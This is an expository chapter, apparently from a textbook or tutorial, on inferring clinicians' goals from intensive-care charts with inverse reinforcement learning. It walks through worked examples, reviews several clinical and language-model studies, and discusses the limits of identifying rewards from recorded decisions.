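Next, the developer lists the reward features, the quantities doctors might care about, such as blood pressure, urine output and drug dose. The simplest reward is a weighted sum of these features, $r(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, and IRL estimates the weights $w$. Raw measurements make poor features because, with a single weight, the reward can only rise or only fall as the measurement increases, while doctors want blood pressure and temperature to stay within a range. The developer can solve this by dividing blood pressure into bands (below 55 mmHg, 55 to 65, 65 to 100, above 100) and giving each band its own weight. Chang and colleagues also apply the reward to the patient's predicted condition after treatment, since a doctor who gives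 a vasopressor is thinking about blood pressure over the next few hours.

Predicting that condition requires a transition model, $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which gives the chance that a patient in situation $s$ will be in situation $s'$ one step after treatment $a$. The sickest patients get the most drugs and also do worst, so a model fitted directly to the charts may predict that the drugs do harm. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues weight each record by the overall probability of the treatment divided by its probability for that patient. Suppose doctors give a vasopressor in 20% of all steps. Among patients who received it, a very ill one with an 80% chance of getting it has a weight of $0.2/0.8=0.25$, and a mildly ill one with a 5% chance has a weight of 4. The correction works only if the charts record the reasons for treatment.

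### A single decision

The developer must also choose a model of how experts decide. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that they usually take the better action but sometimes take a worse one, and that large mistakes are rarer than small ones. If a decision had no later consequences, the probability of each action would be

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta r(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\beta r(s,b)}}$$

where the sum covers every available action $b$. With two actions, this has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model.

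Suppose that in 100 similar cases, clinicians gave a vasopressor 75 times and fluids 25 times. Dividing one probability by the other removes the sum:

$$\frac{\pi(\text{vasopressor}\mid s)}{\pi(\text{fluids}\mid s)}=\frac{75}{25}=3=e^{\beta[r(s,\text{vasopressor})-r(s,\text{fluids})]}$$

With $\beta=1$, the reward for the vasopressor exceeds the reward for fluids by $\ln 3\approx1.10$. The 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 1.55 if the cases are independent. With $\beta=2$, the same charts would give a gap of 0.55, because a more consistent doctor needs a smaller difference in reward to choose the vasopressor three times out of four.

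The calculation treats the 25 fluid decisions as inconsistency, but some of those patients may have differed from the rest in ways the charts do not show.

### When one decision affects the next

A vasopressor given now changes the patient whom the doctor will see in an hour. Maximum-entropy IRL allows for this by replacing the immediate reward with $Q(s,a)$, the reward for the action plus the value of what is likely to follow:

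$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

$$V(s)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{\beta[Q(s,a)-V(s)]}$$

The equations for $Q$ and $V$ are the soft Bellman equations. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives them for $\beta=1$ and solves them by guessing every value of $V$, then recalculating until the values settle. They are called "soft" because $V$ depends on all the actions, whereas in the ordinary Bellman equation it depends only on the best one. The soft version approaches the ordinary one as $\beta$ grows.

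In the single-decision example, if fluids have a value of 0, the vasopressor has a value of $\ln 3$. The soft value is then $V=\ln(3+1)=\ln 4\approx1.39$, and the probability of a vasopressor is $e^{\ln 3-\ln 4}=0.75$, as in the charts.

Later consequences can reverse the meaning of those charts. Suppose the vasopressor brings pressure into range within an hour for 80% of such patients and fluids do so for 30%. Suppose also that being in range is worth 3 more than being out of range. Leaving discounting aside, the vasopressor's later advantage is $(0.8-0.3)\times3=1.5$. The total gap is still $\ln3$, so

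$$r(s,\text{vasopressor})-r(s,\text{fluids})=1.10-1.5=-0.40$$

Although the doctors chose the drug three times out of four, the inferred reward treats the drug itself as a drawback that they accepted to improve the patient's blood pressure. This result depends heavily on the transition model, so an error about the drug's effects leads to an error about what the doctors want. If the true success rates were 60% and 40%, the later advantage would be only 0.6 and the immediate gap would be +0.50, in the drug's favour.

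### Matching feature averages

For a whole set of charts, the developer looks for the weights that make the recorded decisions most probable. The fitting procedure is a loop:

1. Start with a guess at the weights, such as zero for every feature.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equations to get the policy those weights imply.
3. Use the transition model to calculate how much of each feature that policy would accumulate over an average stay.
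4. Compare these totals with the totals in the doctors' charts and adjust the weights.
5. Repeat until the totals agree, then check the predictions on stays that played no part in the fitting.

With $\beta=1$ and no discounting, the adjustment in step 4 is

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,(\bar\phi_{\text{doctors}}-\bar\phi_{w})$$

where $\bar\phi_{\text{doctors}}$ is the average total of each feature in the charts, $\bar\phi_w$ is the average total under the current policy, and $\eta$ is a small step size. If the charts average six hours of vasopressor per stay and the policy would give nine, the weight on vasopressor hours falls. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) shows why this works: the weights that maximise the likelihood are also those that match the feature averages.

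Many policies can match the averages. One could give every patient six hours of the drug, while another gave half of them twelve hours and the rest none. Maximum-entropy IRL picks the matching policy with the highest causal entropy, which measures how spread out the choices are:

$$H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

A single decision adds 0 to the total entropy if the doctor always does the same thing, 0.56 if she splits 75 to 25, and 0.69 if she splits evenly. Maximising the total avoids adding any pattern that the feature averages do not require. This selects one policy, but different rewards may still lead to it.

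"Causal" means that each choice can depend on the past but not the future, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains. The original maximum-entropy method lacked this restriction. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), it also counted randomness in the environment as entropy, which could lead a policy to favour unpredictable situations. In intensive care, a treatment could be rated highly simply because patients' responses to it vary.

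### Working from past records alone

Early IRL programs measured a policy's feature totals by running the policy, usually in a simulator. In a hospital, the developer has to estimate those totals from the charts of patients whose doctors followed a different policy.

One solution is to run the policy inside the fitted transition model. The model is least reliable for treatments that doctors seldom gave, so training needs a penalty for choosing them. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) describes an earlier method of this kind, which alternates between adjusting the reward to make the doctors' decisions more probable and finding a cautious policy for that reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the guarantee for that method under restrictive assumptions. The squared error in the reward is at most a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of records, plus a term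 for errors in the transition model. Four times as many records would halve the first term but might not reduce the second. The proof does not extend directly to neural networks.

Other methods don't use a transition model. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) estimates feature totals directly from records of expert behaviour. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) fits $Q$ to the decisions and derives the reward from it. Avoiding a transition model removes one source of error, but it cannot recover information missing from the charts.

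Developers also keep the policy close to the doctors' behaviour, at least early in training. Chang and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate the doctors, then penalised departures from that policy during the first half of training. The final policy matched the doctors in 74.7% of steps with the penalty and 12.9% without it. A good match may therefore result more from imitation than from the reward.

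### Three intensive-care studies

The best-known clinical examples all used MIMIC-III, a version of the Boston database. They show that a reward can fit past decisions tolerably well and still give little information about what doctors want.

#### Ventilation and sedation

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, studied when doctors take patients off a ventilator and how much propofol they give. After excluding short spells of ventilation and patients who died, they divided the remaining 707 admissions into ten-minute steps. They described each situation with 13 features, and the eight actions combined ventilator on or off with four levels of sedation. They built the reward from seven components with the help of hospital guidelines and used IRL only to find the weights.

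They first tried to match feature totals, but the learning never settled. Some of the totals depended on how long a patient stayed and how often doctors inserted a breathing tube, which varied for reasons unrelated to skill. They switched to Bayesian IRL, which starts with a range of possible weights and favours those that make the recorded decisions $D$ more probable:

$$\Pr(w\mid D)\propto\Pr(w)\prod_i \pi_w(a_i\mid s_i)$$

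The largest inferred weights were for continued time on the ventilator (0.28) and for keeping vital signs within a normal range (0.26). The paper describes time on the ventilator as a penalty, but the printed formula adds it to the reward, so it is unclear whether the weight rewards shorter or longer ventilation.

On 141 admissions set aside for testing, the learned policy chose the same action as the doctors in 53.9% of steps. A policy trained with all seven weights equal matched them in 53.5%. Policies trained with three sets of random weights matched them in only 14% to 24%, so the weights matter, but the results for the inferred weights and equal weights were almost the same. The policy with equal weights also relied most on age, heart rate and breathing rate, so the study is weak evidence for its conclusion that doctors put stability ahead of oxygenation.

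#### Low blood pressure

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, studied the choice between fluids and vasopressors in 16,502 patients. They used half-hour steps and 25 actions, combining five levels of each treatment. In their method, adversarial IRL, a discriminator is trained to distinguish the doctors' decisions from those of a policy. Its output provides the reward used to train the policy to resemble the doctors. The researchers predicted what would happen next by looking up similar patients who had received the same treatment.

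The reward divides each of five measurements into three ranges, because doctors had said that they think in categories such as "acceptable" and "concerning". The measurements are blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine (a marker of kidney function) and lactate, which often rises when tissues lack oxygen. The reward scores all $3^5=243$ combinations of these ranges, and about 73 received a score noticeably different from zero.

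Making the reward readable lowered the policy's agreement with doctors. The imitation policy used as the starting point matched doctors in 73.69% of steps, compared with 71.08% for adversarial IRL with an unrestricted reward and 64.43% for the readable version. Most errors were one dose level away from the doctor's choice, but the policies did worse at high doses, where a mistake matters more.

An intensive-care doctor then reviewed the readable reward. He agreed that high blood pressure and good urine output were the goals. The lower boundary for blood pressure, around 47 mmHg, was below what he expected, but he suggested that doctors might act at 55 to avoid reaching 47. Some middling scores made no sense to him, such as those where creatinine counted for more than blood pressure, even though these treatments hardly affect creatinine. When the researchers reran the program, the highest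 and lowest scores stayed similar, but the order of those in between changed. The review was far more informative than the match rate, but it was only one doctor's opinion.

#### Sepsis

In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) used records of 14,012 patients, with one-hour steps and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Their reward is a weighted sum of changes in standard signs of sepsis, such as organ-failure scores, blood pressure and lactate. They also included blood oxygen and clotting time, which a separate analysis had identified as the measurements most closely related to death. They set the weights using Bayesian IRL.

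The best version of the reward combined blood pressure and lactate with the two added measurements. Yu and Huang estimated that its policy would lower mortality from 14.5% to 11.3%. They estimated the policy's total reward from old records, then used the mortality of patients with similar totals. Sicker patients have lower totals and die more often whatever their treatment, so the relationship between reward and mortality does not show that changing the treatment would save them.

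If a reward explains the doctors' decisions, the best policy for that reward should resemble what they did. Yet across the different rewards, the learned policies generally used about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than the doctors. The doctors may have been overtreating, but the rewards could equally have left out something they cared about.

### What newer work has added

Chang and colleagues showed that a high match rate does not validate a reward. They fitted two rewards to 9,404 intensive-care stays. One was a weighted sum of predicted measurements, and the other used a separate curve for each measurement, so that a middle range could score highest. The resulting policies matched doctors' decisions almost equally often, at 74.8% and 74.7%, compared with 72.0% for imitation. But the weighted sum scored lower blood pressure, higher lactate and deeper unconsciousness as better,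 and its policy never used vasopressors. The curves were mostly consistent with guidelines, with the reward for average blood pressure rising above 65 mmHg and falling beyond 100.

The curves also wrongly gave a high reward to a systolic pressure of 200 and to a heart rate of 20, where there was probably little data to shape them. A doctor can spot such mistakes on a graph within minutes, and the developer can correct them before training an agent. Chang and colleagues also tested their method in a simulator where they had set the true reward themselves, so they could measure how closely the curves recovered it. This can't be done with patient charts, because the true reward is unknown.

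Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, relaxes the assumption that the decisions in every chart follow one fixed reward. One method sorts demonstrations into groups with different rewards. Another divides each stay into phases, which would suit a doctor who first tries to raise blood pressure and later tries to take the patient off the drug. Other methods give more weight to better demonstrations. Islam reports that the methods with changing rewards predicted decisions better than simpler ones on three sets of clinical records. Those comparisons used only old records. The live trial was in a classroom, where students taught by a policy learned from earlier students' decisions did better on a final test than a group without adaptive guidance.

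### Learning from written demonstrations

Many newer decision agents are language models whose action is a written recommendation. Developers usually train them to imitate experts' answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, tested whether the same answers could also supply a reward. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight features: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the shares of five topics, and length. A discriminator $D$ then estimates from those features the chance that an answer is a demonstration and not the model's own work. The reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

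$$r(x,y)=\log D\big(\phi(x,y)\big)$$

The discriminator is a simple formula that uses the features, their squares and their products, so a developer can read its weights. As the model improves, PARED refits the formula to the model's latest answers. It also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point.

The main experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and demonstrations written for adults or for children. A judge model compared the trained model's answers with those of the original. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's answer, excluding ties.

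| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED only | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Imitation, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

PARED worked best as a second stage after imitation when there were many demonstrations, and with few it did better than imitation even when used alone. When Wiliński and colleagues replaced PARED in the second stage with training on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, the win rate fell to 73.8%. This suggests that the reward inferred from the demonstrations captured how much of each quality an answer should have. The result did not hold for another small model, Gemma 3-4B, where training on the two scores reached 75.9% and PARED only 61.8%.

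The weights also showed that the first reward gave credit for length. When the researchers stopped refitting it, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (word fragments) and the win rate dropped to 58.1%. Refitting kept answers near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features worked nearly as well, with a win rate of about 84% whether or not they refitted the reward.

Two larger language models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the demonstrations, although the paper's title suggests that humans did. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores add another model's judgement, so the demonstrations are the only new data but not the only source of values. With real doctors' notes, the choice of features would matter even more. A reward built on these eight features could not capture that doctors always state when to recheck the patient, unless one of the scores happened to reflect it.

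### Choosing between IRL, comparisons and imitation

Imitation is often enough when the agent will advise on the same treatments, for similar patients, in the hospital that supplied the charts. It needs no transition model and predicts doctors' decisions about as well as IRL. It matched those decisions more often than IRL in Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's study and slightly less often in Chang and colleagues'. A developer can train an imitation policy first, then compare it with IRL on data from a hospital or period that neither has seen, preferably one with a different protocol. If IRL does no better there, it is worth using only if doctors want to inspect the inferred goals.

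IRL has the strongest advantage over comparisons when charts are plentiful, specialists have little time, and the decisions span many hours. A doctor can compare two treatments on a screen fairly easily, but comparing two courses of 30 decisions each is much harder, and the charts already contain such sequences. But IRL needs near-optimal decisions, a coherent reward behind them, and enough examples of the choices that matter, according to Templin and colleagues.

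Comparisons are safer when those conditions fail. Tan and colleagues note that a developer can learn from imperfect courses of treatment by comparing them, since knowing which of two poor plans is better is still informative. For the blood-pressure agent, a developer could use IRL on the charts for everyday decisions about fluids and the first vasopressor, and save the specialists' time for comparisons involving a drug too new to appear in the charts.

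## Checking what recorded decisions cannot reveal

An inferred reward can predict every decision in the charts and still be wrong about what the doctors want. More charts from the same hospital may not help, because some differences between rewards don't affect decisions there. The developer needs to know which differences these are and when they would change the agent's advice.

### Different rewards that fit the same decisions

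Maximum-entropy IRL rules out a reward of zero everywhere, because that reward predicts an even split between two treatments, but the doctors in the running example chose a vasopressor in 75 of 100 cases. Some changes to a reward, however, are impossible to detect from recorded decisions.

The simplest change to a reward that recorded decisions cannot reveal is an added constant. Suppose every record covers exactly 48 hours. Adding 1 to the reward for each hour raises every patient's total by the same amount, so no decision changes. The constant would matter if the agent could also decide when patients leave intensive care, because keeping them longer would increase its total reward.

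Multiplying every reward by a positive number also leaves the ranking of treatments unchanged. As with pairwise comparisons, the charts determine only $\beta$ times the reward gap, so a gap of 1.10 with $\beta=1$ and a gap of 2.20 with $\beta=0.5$ both predict a vasopressor 75% of the time. Asking the doctors to judge the same cases again would not distinguish between these possibilities, because it would only measure the same 75%.

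The reward's scale starts to matter when the developer adds a term in fixed units. Suppose a new vasopressor has a side effect, and the developer subtracts 1.5 from the reward for using it. A gap of 1.10 becomes −0.40 and the agent recommends fluids, but a gap of 2.20 becomes 0.70 and it recommends the drug. The developer can avoid this by asking doctors how the side effect compares with a harm already in the reward, such as an hour of low blood pressure, and setting the penalty in proportion to that harm's.

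#### Potential shaping

Potential shaping is harder to spot. It gives each situation a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the change in potential from one hour to the next:

$$r'=r+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Moving to a situation with a higher potential adds a bonus to the reward, and moving back removes it. If the first hour's reward is not discounted and the potential is zero at the end of the stay, the formula's added terms cancel out, except for $-\Phi(s_1)$. This term depends only on the patient's condition on arrival, which no treatment can change, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

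The effect on an agent in new conditions can be large. In the earlier calculation, doctors saw the vasopressor itself as a drawback of 0.40, but accepted it because it brought pressure into range for 80% of patients, compared with 30% for fluids, and being in range was worth 3. If $\Phi$ is 3 when pressure is in range and 0 otherwise, then, ignoring discounting, the bonus adds $(0.8-0.3)\times3=1.50$ to the vasopressor's immediate advantage and turns −0.40 into 1.10. Being in range then has no further value, because the bonus already includes it. Both rewards predict a vasopressor 75% of the time, but the original describes doctors who dislike the drug and give it to bring pressure into range, while the shaped reward describes doctors who simply like giving it.

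Suppose the hospital then buys a better fluid, which brings pressure into range for 70% of patients. Under the original reward, the total gap becomes

$$-0.40+(0.8-0.7)\times3=-0.10$$

which slightly favours fluids. The shaped reward still favours the vasopressor by 1.10. Developers usually store one reward for each situation and action, and this one has the old success rates built into it. If the bonus depended on the pressure each patient actually reached, the reward would adjust to the new fluid, but it could still go wrong if the developer changed the discount factor.

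*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that two rewards rank all policies in the same order only if they differ by rescaling, potential shaping, or moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. A longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), concludes that this ambiguity is harmless in the setting where the developer learned the reward, and also if the hospital then admits a different mix of the same kinds of patient. However, it finds no guarantee once treatments work differently or the discount factor changes.

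This weakens the main argument for IRL over imitation, which is that doctors' priorities should still apply when conditions change. Charts from hospitals with different drugs or equipment would help, because the inferred reward must then fit decisions made under several sets of conditions. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao and colleagues showing that combining data in this way reduces the ambiguity about the reward.

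### Preferences or irrationality

The examples so far assume that the developer knows how doctors turn their preferences into decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, the process, sensible or not, that turns the reward into a policy $\pi$, so that $p(R)=\pi$. An observer who sees only $\pi$ has to infer both $R$ and $p$.

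Suppose a doctor always gives a vasopressor when a patient's blood pressure falls below 65 mmHg. She may want to raise it and choose the right action for that. Or she may want to lower it and always choose the worst action for that goal. She may have no goal and act from habit, or she may care only about performing exactly these actions. All four explanations predict the same decisions for every patient, so watching her for longer cannot separate them. Any reward fits her behaviour if we assume a strange enough planner, meaning the way she turns a reward into actions.

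Preferring the simplest explanation would probably favour the wrong answer. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The program for the doctor who wants low pressure and always fails is hardly longer than the sensible doctor's, because it only adds two minus signs. The program for the habit explanation is close to the shortest possible, since it contains little more than a list of what she does. A realistic account is probably longer, because it also has to state which biases she has and how strong they are.

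They acknowledge that this last step is an argument and not a proof, and the result depends on using a reasonable programming language. They conclude that a developer must add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a sensible choice. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, though people rely on them whenever they judge one another's motives, and often agree.

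In medicine, developers can easily dismiss the extreme cases because they know that doctors don't want their patients' blood pressure to collapse, but a program lacks that common sense. One of the rewards that Chang and colleagues fitted scored lower blood pressure as better, and its match rate did not reveal the problem.

Suppose doctors start vasopressors an hour later at night than during the day. They may think the drug is riskier with fewer nurses to watch the patient, or they may be tired and slow to react. The agent should learn the delay only if it reflects caution, but the charts look the same either way.

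#### Adding assumptions or other data

Some researchers address this by modelling particular biases. According to Skalse and Abate, Evans and colleagues did this for people who give too much weight to immediate rewards, and Singh and colleagues did it for people who are sensitive to risk. Chan and colleagues tested many models from psychology and found that a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrank as the model improved. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data but ran into serious practical difficulties.

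The developer could also collect evidence beyond the recorded decisions. When the night doctors are rested, she could show them two versions of the same charts, one with daytime staffing and one with night staffing. If they delay the drug only in the night version, staffing is probably the reason for the recorded delays. If they start it early in both, tiredness is more likely. This still assumes that a rested doctor's answer is closer to what the developer wants, but doctors can debate that assumption openly, which they couldn't do if it were hidden in a fitting program.

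### What borderline decisions reveal

When decisions involve real uncertainty, a modest assumption can be enough to infer a lot about a person's preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, by Laidlaw and Russell, studies inverse decision theory, which infers how a person weighs two kinds of mistake from a series of separate yes-or-no decisions, such as an emergency doctor's decisions about whether to treat patients for a heart attack.

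Let $q$ be the probability that the patient is having one, given what the doctor can see. Let $c$ be the cost of treating someone who is not, and $1-c$ the cost of failing to treat someone who is. The expected cost of treating is $c(1-q)$ and the expected cost of waiting is $(1-c)q$. Treating is at least as good when

$$(1-c)\,q\ge c\,(1-q)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q\ge c$$

A doctor who starts treating at a 10% risk has $c=0.1$, so she regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Many experts could not state such a ratio if asked, but the risk at which they act reveals it. Clear-cut cases give no information about the ratio, because a doctor with any value of $c$ would treat a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and send home one who certainly is not.

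The number of decisions needed to estimate $c$ to within $\varepsilon$, with a chance of failure of at most $\delta$, is

$$m\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

where $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, $p_c$ is 1, and 185 decisions are enough to estimate $c$ to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. If borderline cases are a tenth as common, the developer needs 1,845. With no borderline cases, no amount of data is enough.

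The formula assumes that the doctor always applies her threshold exactly. Real doctors slip, probably most often on borderline cases, but the developer can still find the threshold. If the chance of treating is $\sigma(\beta[q-c])$, it passes 50% at $q=c$ whatever the value of $\beta$, so the developer can estimate the ratio of the two harms without knowing how consistent the doctor is. Slips increase the number of decisions the developer needs.

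Laidlaw and Russell show that the method can also work for a doctor who ignores useful evidence. If she uses only blood pressure and heart rate, but uses them well, the developer can calculate the risk from those two readings and find her threshold. If the developer does not know which readings she uses, finding her threshold requires further conditions and many more decisions. This result assumes that she prefers right decisions to wrong ones and makes the best use of whatever evidence she considers, so it does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann.

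They also suggest estimating the threshold separately for different groups of patients. A doctor who treats insured patients at a 10% risk but uninsured patients only at 20% is applying two standards, even if the groups differ in how often they have heart attacks.

The weak point is the risk estimate. If the developer's model estimates a risk of 10% when the true risk is 20%, the inferred ratio is nine to one instead of four to one. The theory also covers only single decisions, whereas the blood-pressure agent makes a sequence of them. The theory could still guide data collection, because a few hundred borderline decisions about starting a vasopressor may reveal more than thousands about patients who obviously need one.

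### How wrong the model of choice can be

No model of how doctors choose will be exactly right. Assuming unlimited data, Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong such a model can be before the reward inferred with it becomes misleading.

Their positive result is that a wrong value of $\beta$ does not affect the ranking of policies. This holds for maximum-entropy IRL and for a similar model, Boltzmann rationality, in which the expert values each action as if all her later choices would be the best ones. For the Boltzmann model, they also prove that the best policy under the inferred reward is the best under the true reward, as long as experts choose the best action more often than any other in every situation. Their mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern, so doctors might choose the better treatment 55% of the time on hard charts and 99% of the time on easy ones. The guarantee fails if most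 doctors make the same mistake in some situation. A model that assumes experts choose perfectly has no such guarantee if they make any mistakes.

None of these models can guarantee even the right best policy if the developer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition model. This is a practical problem because developers often pick the discount factor more or less arbitrarily. Suppose doctors will accept a harm of at most 1 now for a benefit that arrives in 24 hours. If their hourly discount factor is 0.98, the benefit is worth $1/0.98^{24}\approx1.6$. A developer who assumes 0.95 will infer $1/0.95^{24}\approx3.4$. The agent will make the same choice as the doctors when the benefit takes 24 hours, but if another treatment delivers it in one hour, the agent will accept a harm of up to 3.3, while the doctors would accept only 1.6.

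In 2023 Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward, but left the question open. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), however, they measured the distance between the true and inferred rewards and found that very mild errors in the model can produce very large errors in the reward. These results show only that such large errors are possible, and a reward with only a few sensible features may be less vulnerable.

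The model can also be wrong about which actions were available to the expert. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that this error can be catastrophic. A hospital that sometimes runs out of infusion pumps should therefore record when it does, so that the developer can remove the vasopressor from the options for those hours.

### Information missing from the charts

Doctors at the bedside see things that nobody records. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which doctors choose between treatments A and B based on a blood-pressure reading. The 25% of patients with a low reading always receive A, and the rest always receive B. Every decision is correct, but the hospital does not keep the reading.

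The patients look alike to a developer with these charts. Doctors gave B to 75 out of 100 of them, so with $\beta=1$, IRL infers a reward gap of 1.10 in favour of B and treats the other 25 decisions as poor. An agent trained on that reward would give B to everyone and be wrong for a quarter of its patients, even though the doctors made no mistakes.

#### The smallest adjustment that explains the decisions

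Benac and colleagues start from the belief that the doctors are nearly always right, and estimate how much information must be missing for that to be true. In the first phase, they run ordinary IRL on the recorded data. In the second, they freeze the resulting reward and give each patient's stay its own adjustments:

$$r_n(x,a)=\bar r(x,a)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\kappa(x,\mu_k)\,z_{n,k,a}$$

Here $x$ is the recorded part of the situation and $\bar r$ is the frozen reward. Each $\mu_k$ is a point among the recorded situations, and $\kappa$ is close to 1 near that point and decreases with distance. The number $z_{n,k,a}$ raises or lowers the reward for action $a$ near that point, for patient $n$ only. The program fits these adjustments to make the doctors' actions probable, with a penalty on the adjustments' total size.

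In the example, the 75 patients who received B need no adjustment. Each of the other 25 needs a bonus of more than 1.10 for treatment A, which averages just over 0.27 across all 100 patients. This average is the measure of potential missing information, but it does not recover the lost readings.

#### Results in simulation and intensive care

In simulated navigation tasks, the program received only an agent's position, while a hidden fact determined whether the agent turned left or right. Ordinary IRL predicted 59% to 68% of actions at the turning points, and the adjustments raised this to at least 97%. The average adjustment rose with the amount of hidden information, not with the number of turns. It was 1.2 when one hidden fact governed a single turn, 1.1 when one fact governed two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts governed two turns.

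Benac and colleagues then hid parts of the record in a cancer-treatment simulator and in real intensive-care data on low blood pressure.

| Data | What the program could see | Match with ordinary IRL | Match with adjustments | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | All but one tissue measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
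| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive features | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The adjustment grew as useful information disappeared. In intensive care, adding features that carry little information about treatment barely changed the adjustment, as should happen with a good measure.

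Benac and colleagues compare their 89% to 91% match in intensive care favourably with the 50% to 60% that earlier methods achieved on the same task, but they measured the match on the same decisions they had used to fit each stay's adjustments. With 30 points and four actions, each stay had 120 adjustable numbers. A new patient has no past decisions to fit, so the match is weak evidence of how well the method would predict treatment.

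The remaining adjustment of 5.63 is also ambiguous. It may reflect bedside information, but the method would need similar adjustments if each stay had a different doctor with different habits. The method cannot distinguish these explanations because it assumes that the doctors were right. It is most useful for finding which decisions to investigate. In the cancer simulator with only time visible, large adjustments clustered around months 3, 9 and 22, where ordinary IRL also predicted badly. A developer who found such a cluster in hospital charts could ask doctors what else they consider at that point.

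### Removing decisions far from the consensus

*Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* instead treats unusual decisions as probable mistakes. The study used records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. The researchers sorted patients' conditions into 200 groups and fitted a reward to all the records. For each decision, they calculated how far the expected reward of the doctor's action fell short of that of the best available action. They ranked the stays by average shortfall, removed the worst half, and fitted the reward again. They also tried keeping 20% or 80% of the stays and reported the same general pattern.

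When a condition's reward changed, it mostly rose for low blood pressure, while the changes were more evenly spread for sepsis. The sepsis rewards also varied widely between the first fit and the second, including in repeated runs. Besides the difference between Black and White patients, the low blood pressure records showed differences by insurance and marital status. Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, stood to gain more from consensus treatment than those on Medicare, which mainly covers older people. Single patients stood to gain more than married, divorced or widowed ones. The researchers suggest that relatives may speak up for some patients, but age could also explain part of the difference.

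The paper's results and discussion report none of these gaps in sepsis, although its introduction swaps the two diseases. The evidence on race is also weaker than its p-value of 0.036 suggests, because the researchers tested four characteristics in each of two diseases, and one of eight tests could easily produce a value that low by chance. The difference by marital status was far too strong to be explained this way.

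#### Whether the minority was wrong

The method assumes that a decision far from the consensus is probably worse, but the study offers little support for this. Patients in the removed stays were not significantly more or less likely to die in hospital (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis). Death is a crude measure and patients differ in how ill they are, so this doesn't show that the decisions were equally good. Stays with low scores did tend to end in conditions that the reward rated poorly, but the scores came from the same kind of learned reward, so this evidence is partly circular.

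The score also covers only the next step. A treatment that makes little difference in the next hour but prevents kidney failure tomorrow would score poorly unless the learned reward was already higher for the conditions that lead to that outcome.

When a profession is changing its practice for good reasons, the people who are right can be in the minority. Suppose 70 doctors out of 100 start a drug late and 30 correctly start it early. IRL with $\beta=1$ gives a reward gap of $\ln(70/30)=0.85$ in favour of starting late. If pruning removes 20 of the early starters, the gap becomes $\ln(70/10)=1.95$. The reward then favours the worse treatment more than twice as strongly, and the remaining decisions agree better with one another, which could look like an improvement.

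Pruning is easier to defend for clear lapses, such as a dose ten times the normal range, than for choices on which competent doctors differ. The researchers acknowledge that a clear consensus may not exist and that errors in the first reward can cause good data to be removed. They suggest running the first fit from several random starting points and removing only the stays that score badly every time. This would protect against an unstable fit, but not against a mistake that most doctors share.

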